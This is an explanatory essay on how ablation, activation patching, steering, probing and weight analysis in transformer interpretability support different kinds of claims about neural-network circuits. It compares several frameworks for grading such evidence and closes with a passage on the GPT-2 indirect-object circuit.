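# Which Evidence Supports Which Claim About a Neural Network Circuit

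## Circuits, interventions and levels of explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers have every parameter of the network, can rerun any computation exactly and can intervene wherever they like, yet still do not understand the system. They therefore experiment by changing something inside the network, running it and observing what happens to the output. From the results, they conclude that some part of the network is responsible for a behaviour, holds a piece of information or carries out a procedure. An experiment can support one of these conclusions without supporting the others, and which it supports depends mostly on what the experimenter did to the model.

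### The transformer and its circuits

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads and one MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and each of these computes a vector of its own and adds it to the running total. That running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as

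$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after the layer. (They leave out a normalisation step, which mostly rescales the stream.) Components only ever add to the stream, so its final value is the input vectors plus everything that every head and MLP block wrote along the way. This makes it meaningful to ask what a single head contributed. The contributions are not independent, though: a late head computes its vector from what earlier ones wrote, so taking away one term of the sum can change others.

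An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it computes how much weight to give the other positions it has access to, and copies over a transformed version of the information there. An MLP block processes each position separately, passing the vector through a wide row of simple nonlinear units called neurons. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts these into probabilities for the next token.

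A component is any unit that a researcher can intervene on, such as a head, an MLP block, a neuron, or a learned feature (typically a direction in activation space that corresponds to some concept). Its activation is the value it takes on a given input. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that someone claims is responsible for a behaviour. In practice, "a behaviour" means a set of prompts and a score on them. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest such subset.

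### What researchers do to the model

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation while the model runs on a prompt. Zero ablation replaces the activation with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a dataset, so the component still makes its usual contribution but no longer responds to the prompt. Resample ablation uses the component's activation on a different prompt.

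Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero is an arbitrary replacement for a component's output. If a head's output is normally close to some large value, later components are trained to work with that value, and replacing it with zeros can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens*, part of an online scheme for grading circuit claims, therefore treats the type of ablation as part of the claim. "Necessary under zero ablation" and "necessary under resample ablation" are then separate findings, which seems right.

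Activation patching is more selective because the researcher chooses which run the replacement comes from. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, describes three runs of the model. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the model runs on the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the saved activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

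The pair of prompts determines what a patching experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel as the leader of a country and one about Joe Biden. This finds components that treat the two names differently, but it misses those that lead the model to answer with a country, even if the answer depends heavily on them, because that part of the computation is the same in both runs.

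Usually one prompt, the clean one, produces the behaviour and the other, the corrupted one, does not. Noising copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising does the reverse to see whether the behaviour returns. Resample ablation is the same operation as noising, and the two differ only in how carefully the other prompt is chosen. Path patching refines ordinary patching by changing the input to just one later component instead of all of them, so it can distinguish a head that acts on the output directly from one that acts through another head.

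Some researchers use "interchange intervention" as another name for activation patching. The term is more useful in a narrower sense, which requires a hypothesis about what an activation represents. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that a certain activation represents the sum of the first two. She runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and replaces that activation with its value from a run on 4 + 5 + 6. If she is right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. Without the patch, the two runs give 6 and 15, so a patch that transferred the final answer would give 15 and fail the test.

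Steering adds a vector to an activation instead of replacing the activation, so $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a chosen direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers often set $v$ to the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Unlike a patched activation, which comes from a real run of the model, a steered one may not resemble anything the model produces unaided. One pitfall listed in Mechanistic Validity is steering that works only at strengths that also damage unrelated abilities.

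The last two methods do not change the model's computation. A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that a researcher trains on stored activations to predict some property of the input. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the model uses it, since later layers may be unaffected by it. Low accuracy is poor evidence that the information is absent, because the probe may be too weak to find it. One partial safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy reflects the classifier more than the model.

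Weight analysis infers what a component can compute from its parameters, without using any prompts. The product of two of a head's matrices determines what the head adds to the residual stream when it attends to a given token. A researcher can follow that product through to the logits to check whether the head raises the score of the token it attended to, which would make it a copying head. This does not show whether the head attends to the right token on the relevant prompts. Similarly, one head's weights may allow it to read what an earlier head writes even if nothing relevant passes between them on the task. Mechanistic Validity compares this to brain regions that are connected by fibres but do not work together on a given task.

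### Necessity and sufficiency

We need a number to say whether a behaviour broke or came back, so let $f(x)$ be the model's score on prompt $x$. A common choice is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda trust it more than the probability of the right answer, because components add to logits roughly linearly, while adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

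For a component or circuit $C$,

$$\text{necessity}(C) = \frac{f(x) - f(x \text{ with } C \text{ ablated})}{f(x)},$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(C) = \frac{f(x \text{ with everything except } C \text{ ablated})}{f(x)}.$$

Necessity is the share of the score that disappears when $C$ is removed, and sufficiency is the share that remains with $C$ alone. When $C$ is a whole circuit, researchers usually call its sufficiency faithfulness. Barez and colleagues use the same ratios with averages over many prompts, and recommend comparing each ratio with the result for a random, same-sized set of components.

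By these definitions, the necessity of $C$ equals one minus the sufficiency of everything else. Noising everything *outside* a circuit therefore tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this test for confirming a circuit. The common pairing of noising with necessity and denoising with sufficiency is a fair summary for single components, but it doesn't cover this case. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, an online essay, separates the choice of patching direction from the choice of whether to patch the component or its surroundings.

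The formulas assume that a score of 0 means the behaviour is absent. Suppose the logit difference is +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on a corrupted prompt whose right answer is "Rome". If noising a component flips the output all the way, its necessity comes out as (4 − (−4))/4 = 2, which is not a share of anything. The usual repair is to measure from the corrupted run:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{f(\text{patched}) - f(\text{corrupted})}{f(\text{clean}) - f(\text{corrupted})}.$$

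Barez and colleagues note that the recovery score is unreliable when the two runs score nearly alike. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a worse problem, a false positive. If a patch just damages the corrupted run so that the model no longer prefers either city, the logit difference goes from −4 to 0 and the recovery score is one half, though the patch has restored nothing. Checking each logit separately reveals the error. Scores can also exceed 1, because some heads consistently reduce the model's preference for the right answer, and a circuit without them can outperform the full model.

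"Sufficient" also has a weaker sense. Under the formula above, the researcher ablates everything outside $C$. In a restoration test, she runs the whole model on the corrupted prompt and patches in only the clean activations of $C$. Components after $C$ can then process the restored activations as usual, even if they are outside the circuit. Mechanistic Validity notes that restoration typically gives higher scores for this reason. "The circuit recovers most of the behaviour" can describe either test, so readers should check which one the paper used.

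### A model with two heads

A hypothetical model has two heads, $a$ and $b$, each of which outputs 0 or 1. Both output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and ablating a head sets its output to 0. In one version of the model, the score is $4\cdot\max(a,b)$, which acts as an OR gate because one head outputting 1 is enough for the full score. In another, the score is $4\cdot a\cdot b$, which acts as an AND gate because both heads must output 1.

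| | Score $4\cdot\max(a,b)$ | Score $4\cdot a\cdot b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 4 | 4 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Noising $a$ (clean run, $a$ set to 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Denoising $a$ (corrupted run, $a$ set to 1) | 4 | 0 |
| Necessity of $a$ | 0 | 1 |
| Sufficiency of $a$ | 1 | 0 |

The entries for $b$ are identical. Each head is sufficient but not necessary in the max model, and necessary but not sufficient in the product model.

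Suppose a researcher tests the heads one at a time. If she uses only noising, she finds no effect in the max model, because the intact head keeps the score up. She may well conclude that neither head matters, even though removing both would take the score from 4 to 0. If she uses only denoising, she finds no effect in the product model, because restoring one head doesn't help while the other is still corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with a third component that combines the other two and feeds the output. In an AND circuit, noising identifies all three components and denoising identifies only the third. The reverse is true in an OR circuit.

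So a null result from patching in one direction is weak evidence that the patched component lacks the information. *PatchLens* states that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. That inference is wrong in the product model, where head $a$ carries the information but patching it has no effect because $b$ is still corrupted.

Both arrangements occur in real transformers. A head that depends on an earlier head gives something like an AND. Backup heads, which contribute little until another head fails and then take over part of its work, give something like an OR. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the takeover tends to be incomplete, so noising usually still reveals the original head but makes it look less important than it is.

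Testing the two heads together does not show which rule the model uses, because the pair scores 1 for necessity and 1 for sufficiency under both rules. A perfectly faithful circuit is thus compatible with different accounts of how its parts combine. Here, four runs covering every setting of $a$ and $b$ would distinguish the two rules. A circuit of twenty such heads would require $2^{20}$ runs, about a million.

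The toy example also shows how the choice of ablation affects the scores. If $a$ is 1 on half the prompts in the dataset, mean ablation sets it to 0.5 instead of 0. The necessity of $a$ in the product model then drops from 1 to 0.5, although the model is unchanged. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that varying the corruption method or the metric could lead to quite different interpretations of real language models.

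Denoising identifies a cross-section of a circuit, through which all the information needed for the behaviour passes, but it can miss everything upstream. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both input words. Denoising finds only the neuron, and restoring that neuron alone brings back the whole behaviour. The head is still necessary, because the neuron's clean activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel".

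### Marr's levels

The Nobel circuit also helps distinguish kinds of explanation. In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr described three levels of explanation for a machine that processes information. The computational level concerns what problem the machine solves and why that is the right problem. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents its input and output, and the steps it takes from one to the other. The implementational level concerns what physically carries this out.

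At the computational level, the Nobel circuit completes a familiar phrase. At the algorithmic level, it brings the previous word forward and then looks up the pair. The implementational description specifies which head and neuron carry out these steps. Different algorithms can fit the same computational description. For example, a model in which a single head promoted "Prize" whenever "Nobel" appeared anywhere earlier would also complete the phrase, but it would go wrong on different sentences.

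Authors disagree slightly about what belongs at the lowest level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the matrix multiplications and the hardware there, and note that researchers already know essentially all of this in formal terms. Mechanistic Validity uses "implementational" for the finding that particular weights or activations carry a mechanism. This usage fits the experiments better. It makes most results about necessity and sufficiency implementational, and researchers don't know those results before running the experiments.

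Marr put representation and algorithm on one level, and he had a reason. A procedure has to work on something in some format; long multiplication suits decimal digits and is hopeless with Roman numerals. Recent interpretability work tends to pull the two apart. Mechanistic Validity lists "algorithmic" and "representational" as separate entries among seven levels of description, and the 2026 schemes for matching evidence to claims depend on distinctions of this sort. Ayonrinde and Jaburi keep Marr's three levels but treat representation separately, with three conditions that they paraphrase from Harding (2023). An activation represents a property if

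- it carries information about the property, so that a probe can read it;
- the model uses that information, so that removing it harms performance;
- it can misrepresent, so that patching the information into an input that lacks the property makes the model err in a predictable way.

None of these conditions covers what the model does with the property afterwards, which is a good argument for the split. The two heads could represent the same facts about the prompt in the max model and the product model, and the rule that combines them would still differ. The condition about use has the same problem as necessity. Erasing the information from one head of the max model changes nothing, because the other head has it too. Barez and colleagues warn that when an experiment erases a property from activations, unchanged performance does not establish that the model ignores the property.

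Claims at the computational level are the most vulnerable to testing on too few prompts. If a researcher tests the Nobel circuit only on "Nobel Peace", her results fit a circuit for that phrase, a circuit for the names of prizes, and a circuit for any two-word cue. More patching on the same prompt would not show which of these is correct. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching supports no claims about behaviour outside the prompts used, so a claim about which ability a circuit explains needs evidence from other prompts and tasks.

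## Schemes for matching evidence to claims

Patching results hold only for the prompts tested, and every other method has its own limits. In 2026 several groups tried to set out these limits systematically so that readers can check whether a paper's evidence is the right kind for its conclusion. The most explicit attempt is a grid in Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, with methods as rows and kinds of claim as columns.

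Mechanistic Validity is an unrefereed proposal. Its front page lists no author or institution, and there appears to be no companion paper. One page is dated 16 May 2026. Its pages are also inconsistent in places. *The Five Validity Types* states that no published paper has earned the scheme's top grade, "Validated", but *Case Studies* gives that grade, "within scope", to an account of how a toy transformer does modular addition. The two grades just below the top appear in opposite orders on two pages. The credibility of the rules therefore depends entirely on the arguments given for them.

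### The matrix

Researchers fill in the grid separately for each circuit, marking each cell to show whether evidence from that method confirms the claim, contradicts it or is missing. A fourth mark, ∅, means that no result from the method could support the claim. Only the ∅ marks apply to every circuit, and the site lists just some of them.

In the table's columns, a representational claim is that a component encodes X, an algorithmic claim is that it carries out procedure Y, and a computational claim is that the model solves problem Z using this mechanism. Bold entries are based on statements on the site, beside the grid or on other pages. Plain entries are inferences from how the methods work. "In part" means the claim also needs another kind of evidence.

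| Method | Necessity | Sufficiency | Representational | Algorithmic | Computational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | **Yes** | Yes, if everything else is ablated | **∅** | **∅** | **∅** |
| Activation patching | Yes, by noising | **Yes** | In part | **In part** | **In part** |
| Interchange intervention | In part | In part | **Yes with a linear map; ∅ with an unconstrained nonlinear one** | **Yes, with a stated causal model** | In part |
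| Steering | ∅ | In part | In part | In part | In part |
| Weight analysis | In part | In part | In part | In part | In part |
| Observation | **∅** | **∅** | In part | In part | In part |

Most of the inferred cells fall between a plain yes and impossible. Weight analysis, for example, normally needs support from runs on actual prompts, but a complete enough analysis of a small network could settle any of the five claims, because the weights and the prompt together determine the output. Steering gets an ∅ for necessity because adding something to the activation can't show that the model needed what was already there.

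Observation gets a ∅ because two things can occur together when they share a common cause. For example, an earlier layer may produce both a pattern in layer 12 and the model's answer. One sort of interchange intervention gets a ∅ because Sutter and colleagues (2025) found that if the researcher may use any nonlinear map to locate a variable in the activations, the swaps succeed almost perfectly even in a network with random, untrained weights.

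The three ∅ cells for ablation matter most, because Mechanistic Validity considers drawing algorithmic or computational conclusions from ablation evidence alone to be the field's most common failure. It argues that removing a component tests whether the behaviour needs it, not what the component holds or does. Its *Causal Evidence* gives the example of a wire, which computes nothing even though cutting it stops the signal. It adds that a bottleneck is necessary for every computation that passes through it but carries out none of them in particular.

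This is a good argument about a single ablation, but the stronger claim, "cannot in principle", is wrong for the algorithmic column. In the two-head model from the previous section, ablating one head distinguishes the two rules, although ablating both does not. A set of ablations can therefore distinguish an OR from an AND, and how the parts combine is a fact about the algorithm.

Neuroscientists have used the same design on animals. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues (2016) on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a delay. Activity in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. Each side might have kept the plan by itself, the two sides might have held redundant copies, or each might have depended on the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one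 side, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay. The results suggested that the two sides are partly redundant and coupled, so either can restore the other. Silencing is a form of ablation, and no single ablation would have supported this conclusion.

### How claims drift upwards

Mechanistic Validity is more convincing about a habit of writing that it calls upward drift. Its main example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Ablation and patching produce a list of attention heads, which is an implementational result. Some of these heads are then called "name-mover heads", which is an algorithmic claim because the name describes a procedure. The final claim, that the model "computes indirect object identification"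 through the circuit, is computational. According to the site, the whole drift takes three sentences and adds no new evidence.

Ablation or patching can support the claim that head 9 in layer 9 belongs to the circuit, which is a claim about the head's identity. Calling the head a name-mover is a claim about its role. Mechanistic Validity's *philosophy of science* describes this as the difference between observable and theoretical terms. A researcher can measure how much the head's output raises the score of the right name, but "name-mover" is an interpretation of that measurement. To support it, she would check that the head's weights fit copying, that the head does not do the same thing on inputs where the label implies it shouldn't, and that she can use the label to predict something she hasn't yet measured.

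Mechanistic Validity's *Interpretive Validity* sets out what a researcher may claim about this head as her evidence accumulates:

| Evidence | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| Ablation | The head is necessary for the task |
| The above, and weights that fit copying | The head carries out a copying operation |
| The above, and interchange interventions guided by a causal model | The head performs the name-moving step of the algorithm |
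| The above, and behavioural tests on other architectures | The head solves the sub-problem of identifying the indirect object |

The first three rows make sense, though patterns of ablations can partly substitute for the evidence in the third. The last row is odd because finding similar behaviour in another architecture helps to show that language models in general have the mechanism, but doesn't help much to decide which problem it solves in GPT-2 small. A circuit that handled any two-word cue might appear in ten models, and a researcher who tested all ten only on "Nobel Peace" could still mistake it for a circuit about prizes. Elsewhere on the same page, the requirement for a computational claim is to characterise the behaviour across different sets of prompts, which fits the question better.

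Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* offers a simple way to prevent drift. Researchers should first write their conclusion at the lowest level that the evidence supports, and raise it only when they can point to evidence for the higher level. This seems to be good advice even for those who reject the rest of the scheme. Researchers can still use convenient names such as "name-mover head" to label a hypothesis, as long as nobody later cites the label as the result.

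### Causal relevance and causal role

Hu and colleagues describe the middle step of this drift as confusing causal relevance with causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. An intervention's effect can be consistent with several roles.

Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts the birds' singing at once, but if the region is permanently destroyed, their singing suffers for a while and then recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream, so its effect does not isolate what the region itself does. Language models have a related problem because backup components compensate for a removed component by different amounts on different inputs. The measured effect therefore combines what the component did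 with how the rest of the network changed in response to its removal.

Their remedy is to state the hypothesised operation before intervening and to derive predictions from it. The predictions should cover where and when the effect occurs, which later quantities it changes, and which it barely changes. If a head copies a name, for example, replacing the name it attends to should raise the new name's score as well as lower the old one's. A researcher who records only the drop in the right answer's score can't distinguish these two outcomes.

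Causal role is the third of their five principles. The others, along with a preliminary one about measurement, cover different gaps between a result and a mechanism:

- Results depend on how researchers measure, so the choice of method is part of the evidence.
- The unit of explanation (neuron, head, feature, circuit or population) is a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, experimenters could still decode task variables from population activity after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for them.
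- Information in a system may go unused. Experimenters can decode the category of an object from much of the human visual system, but only some of these representations predict how people categorise it.
- Knowing the role of each component does not show how the roles depend on each other, which was the question in the mouse experiment.
- Researchers should look for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and model sizes, and then reconsider whether they chose the right unit at the start.

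Hu and colleagues want researchers to return to these questions repeatedly instead of treating them as a checklist. This makes their scheme less rigid than the matrix, but also less useful for judging a particular paper. They don't specify how much evidence is enough to move from relevance to role, and they don't apply all the principles to any single language-model circuit.

### Pearl's ladder

In *Position*, a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) instead sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. *What's your Use Case?* had already based a taxonomy of interpretability claims on the same hierarchy. The basic rule is that evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

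Suppose a model reads a film review and then continues the sentence "Overall, the film was" with "good" or "bad". Let $h$ be the model's activation at layer 12, $s$ the review's sentiment and $y$ the word it outputs.

At the first rung, a researcher asks whether the activation and the sentiment go together:

$$p(s \mid h) \neq p(s).$$

Joshi and colleagues imagine a linear probe that predicts sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy on new texts. This would support the claim that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, but not that layer 12 computes sentiment or that the model uses it there.

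At the second rung, she sets the activation to some value $\tilde h$ herself and asks whether the verdicts change:

$$p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := \tilde h)) \neq p(y).$$

The "do" marks a value that the experimenter sets rather than observes. Ablation, patching and steering all set values in this way. A positive result shows that this change to layer 12 affects verdicts on the reviews she tested.

The third rung concerns a single case, such as whether a model that classified the film in review $x_0$ as bad would have classified it as good if its layer-12 activation had been $\tilde h$. Joshi and colleagues write the hypothetical output as $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0)$.

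Even evidence from the right rung may fit several explanations. If sentiment and topic always change together in the reviews, no analysis of those reviews can separate a sentiment variable from a topic variable. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. The claims a researcher can establish depend on which interactions she has tried.

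The ladder handles the gap between a probe and an intervention well, but it is less good at sorting the claims above. Joshi and colleagues wrote a codebook to count how often published wording goes beyond its method, and it puts "encodes", "represents", "computes" and "the circuit" all on the third rung. In the matrix these are different kinds of claims, which need different experiments. Elsewhere in the paper, Joshi and colleagues state that even third-rung evidence does not support a claim such as "layer 5 encodes location", because that is a general claim about a mechanism and a counterfactual concerns one forward pass. They are right, but it follows that no rung supports "encodes", even though the codebook puts it on the third. They acknowledge that "the circuit" may be a name for the circuit the researchers found, and not a claim that there is only one.

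### Does necessity need a counterfactual?

Joshi and colleagues also put necessity on the third rung. If $S$ is a set of components, their condition is

$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0),$$

so that on this input the output would have been different with $S$ set to zero. They argue that testing this requires a structural model, meaning an account of how the variables depend on each other and which of them stay fixed. Their codebook accordingly treats "necessary", when the evidence is an ablation, as an overstatement by one rung.

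Suppose a patient takes a drug and recovers, and we want to know whether she would have recovered without it. Nobody can rerun her illness without the drug, and a trial on other patients gives only an average. Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps. Abduction infers the unobserved facts about this patient from what happened to her, action changes the treatment, and prediction works out the result with those facts held fixed. Abduction requires assumptions that we cannot fully test with the data.

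A forward pass leaves almost nothing to infer by abduction, because the researcher has the prompt and the weights, which determine every activation (apart from small rounding differences between computers). If the model picks its next token at random, she can reuse the same random numbers or just compare logits. She can therefore answer the third-rung question with a second-rung experiment on one prompt, by rerunning $x_0$ with $S$ set to zero and reading off $y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0)$.

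A researcher can also measure an ablation's effect on each prompt, which reveals effects that cancel out in the average. If an ablation raises the score by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the average effect is zero, although the component matters on every prompt. In a drug trial, a drug with this pattern of effects would be hard to distinguish from one that does nothing for anyone.

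Some of what Joshi and colleagues ask for is still missing after the rerun. For example, the phrase "without $S$" does not specify the type of ablation.

Another is how the rest of the network is allowed to respond. Suppose the score is $4\cdot\max(a,b)$, and head $b$ is now a backup that outputs 1 only when $a$ outputs 0. In the clean run, $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and the score is 4. If the researcher ablates $a$ and lets $b$ respond, the score stays at 4, so the necessity of $a$ is 0. If she ablates $a$ and holds $b$ at its clean value, the score falls to 0, so the necessity of $a$ is 1. Both results are exact, but the first measures whether the model can do without $a$, and the second measures whether it was relying on $a$ in the original run. Researchers therefore need to state what they hold fixed, though one sentence in the methods section is enough.

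Uniqueness is harder to establish. The codebook's example of a necessity test is the finding that no alternative achieves the same behaviour, which is a claim about uniqueness. Ablation provides a little evidence for such a claim. If $S$ has a necessity of 1, everything outside $S$ scores 0 without it, so no route that bypasses $S$ produces the behaviour, unless some component outside $S$ is suppressing that route. But many different circuits could still share $S$. The checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes whether a circuit stays the same across random seeds and across ways of breaking ties during pruning, since a circuit that changes may be one of several equally plausible ones.

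The case for a structural model is strongest when the claim concerns a concept instead of a component. Suppose we ask whether the model would have called the film good if the review had been positive but otherwise the same. We can't answer until we specify which part of the activation holds sentiment and what counts as "otherwise the same", and rerunning the model can't settle either. Joshi and colleagues are therefore right about concepts, but an ordinary ablation is the right evidence for the claim that a head or set of heads is necessary under a stated ablation and on stated prompts.

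### Six levels of claim about a feature

Claims about concepts are the subject of a scale in Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review of superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The scale has six levels:

1. Representation: some decoder predicts the feature from the activation better than a predictor that doesn't use the activation.
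2. Accessibility: a decoder of a stated type recovers the feature's value to within a stated error.
3. Identification: a method recovers the feature's direction itself from samples of activations, up to order, sign and scale.
4. Functional substitution: the model behaves the same when its activation is replaced by a reconstruction from the features.
5. Causal deployment: ablating or steering the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
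6. Mechanistic faithfulness: the account predicts the results of changes, both inside the model and in its behaviour, that it was not fitted to.

Shi and colleagues warn that meeting one level does not guarantee meeting the earlier ones. A decoder may recover a feature's values even though many sets of directions fit the data equally well, which satisfies level 2 but not level 3. Similarly, a reconstruction may preserve the model's behaviour without reproducing the original computation, which satisfies level 4 but not level 6.

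The reference to a stated type of decoder is important, as one of their examples shows. Two independent features $f_1$ and $f_2$ each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the network stores both in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder can read $f_1$ as 1 when $h$ is positive and as 0 otherwise. It is wrong only when both features are 1, which happens with probability $p^2$. Since the variance of $f_1$ is $p(1-p)$, the share of variance that the decoder explains is

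$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For $p = 0.01$ this is about 0.99. The best linear decoder gets exactly 0.5 for every $p$, because $f_1$ and $f_2$ contribute equally to the variance of $h$. A researcher with a linear probe would conclude that the network stores the feature poorly, even though it is almost perfectly readable. But allowing any decoder could overstate what the network has learned, since Sutter and colleagues' result on untrained networks shows that a sufficiently flexible map can find a lot in a network that has learned nothing. A claim at level 2 therefore means little unless it specifies the decoder.

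Level 6 is a better standard for algorithmic claims than anything in the matrix because it doesn't depend on the researcher's choice of tool. It requires her to correctly predict something new. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a way to enforce this requirement. Researchers register a prediction before they generate the test data, test it blind on models they have not yet examined, and only then intervene, with controls.

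These schemes use the word "represents" in incompatible ways. Shi and colleagues treat representation as the lowest level, and a good probe is enough to establish it. Hu and colleagues likewise distinguish information that is merely represented from information the model uses. Mechanistic Validity requires an interchange intervention with a constrained map, and Joshi and colleagues put "represents" on their top rung. So if a paper reports a good probe and concludes that layer 12 represents sentiment, its conclusion is correct under the first two schemes and overstated under the other two. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take three conditions from Harding that agree with the stricter sense, since they require use and the possibility of error as well as information.

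### Ablating a direction

In that stricter sense, ablation should provide some evidence for representational claims, because researchers test whether a model uses information by removing it. Yet the matrix marks ablation as ∅ for these claims, on the grounds that it tests necessity and not what is represented. That reasoning applies to ablating a whole head, which may represent many things at once, but it applies less clearly to ablating a direction that a researcher chose because she thinks it represents sentiment.

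Let $v$ be that direction, with length 1. She removes it from the activation with

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

In two dimensions with $v = (1, 0)$, removing the component along $v$ moves a positive review at $(3, 4)$ and a negative one at $(-3, 4)$ to the same point, $(0, 4)$, so later layers that receive only this activation process them identically. Real reviews also differ in many other directions, so it is a substantive finding if the model's verdicts stop following the reviews' sentiment while it still handles their topic and grammar normally, and if removing random directions has no such effect.

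Researchers already erase decoded properties from activations in roughly this way. The probe shows that the activations contain the information, and the ablation shows that the model uses it. Together they cover two of Harding's three conditions. The third, that the representation can be wrong, needs a different experiment, such as patching in the value from a positive review and checking whether the model praises a film the reviewer hated.

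In the site's defense, the ablation arguably still doesn't show what $v$ holds, because the label "sentiment" comes from the probe's training data. Suppose all the positive reviews were of comedies and all the negative ones of horror films. Then $v$ might hold genre, which the model might use as a shortcut to its verdict. Removing $v$ would spoil the verdicts on these reviews whether it held sentiment or genre.

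But the researcher can repeat the ablation on hostile reviews of comedies and warm reviews of horror films. If the model's verdicts followed sentiment within each genre before the ablation but not after, $v$ carried information about sentiment. If they still follow sentiment within each genre, and the model has lost only its general tendency to favour comedies, genre is the better label for $v$. This ablation distinguishes between two claims about what is represented, so the ∅ is too strong. The matrix already treats interchange interventions differently depending on the map, and it could likewise separate ablating a whole component from ablating a hypothesised direction.

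However, as with one head of the max model, a null result would not show that the model ignores sentiment, because the model may also represent sentiment along another direction.

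## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced name-mover heads as part of a circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The circuit is a good case for matching evidence to claims because they combined ablation, patching and weight analysis to study it and reported a test that it failed. Several later teams have also rechecked the circuit.

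### The task and the score

A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates filled with random first names, places and objects. Some prompts mention the indirect object first, as in this example, and others mention the subject first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave...").

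Their main score is the logit difference, in this case the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averages 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the right name has the higher logit on 99.3% of them. The average probability of the right name is only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to other words. So the score measures how well the model chooses between the two names, not how likely it is to predict a name at all. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of such prompts right. This is compatible with the 99.3% if it counts only prompts where the right name has a higher logit than every other token.

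Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit carries out a three-step algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

### Working backwards from the output

They found the circuit mainly with path patching, starting at the logits and asking at each stage which heads feed the parts already found. To test whether head $h$ acts directly on some receiver, they

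- run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both runs;
- run the original prompt again with every head frozen at its original output, except $h$, which gets its output from the three-name prompt, and save the input that the receiver would now get;
- run the original prompt a last time, replacing only the receiver's input with the saved one, and let everything after the receiver respond normally.

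Freezing the other heads stops $h$ from acting through them. The MLP blocks are not frozen, so a "direct" effect here may still pass through one.

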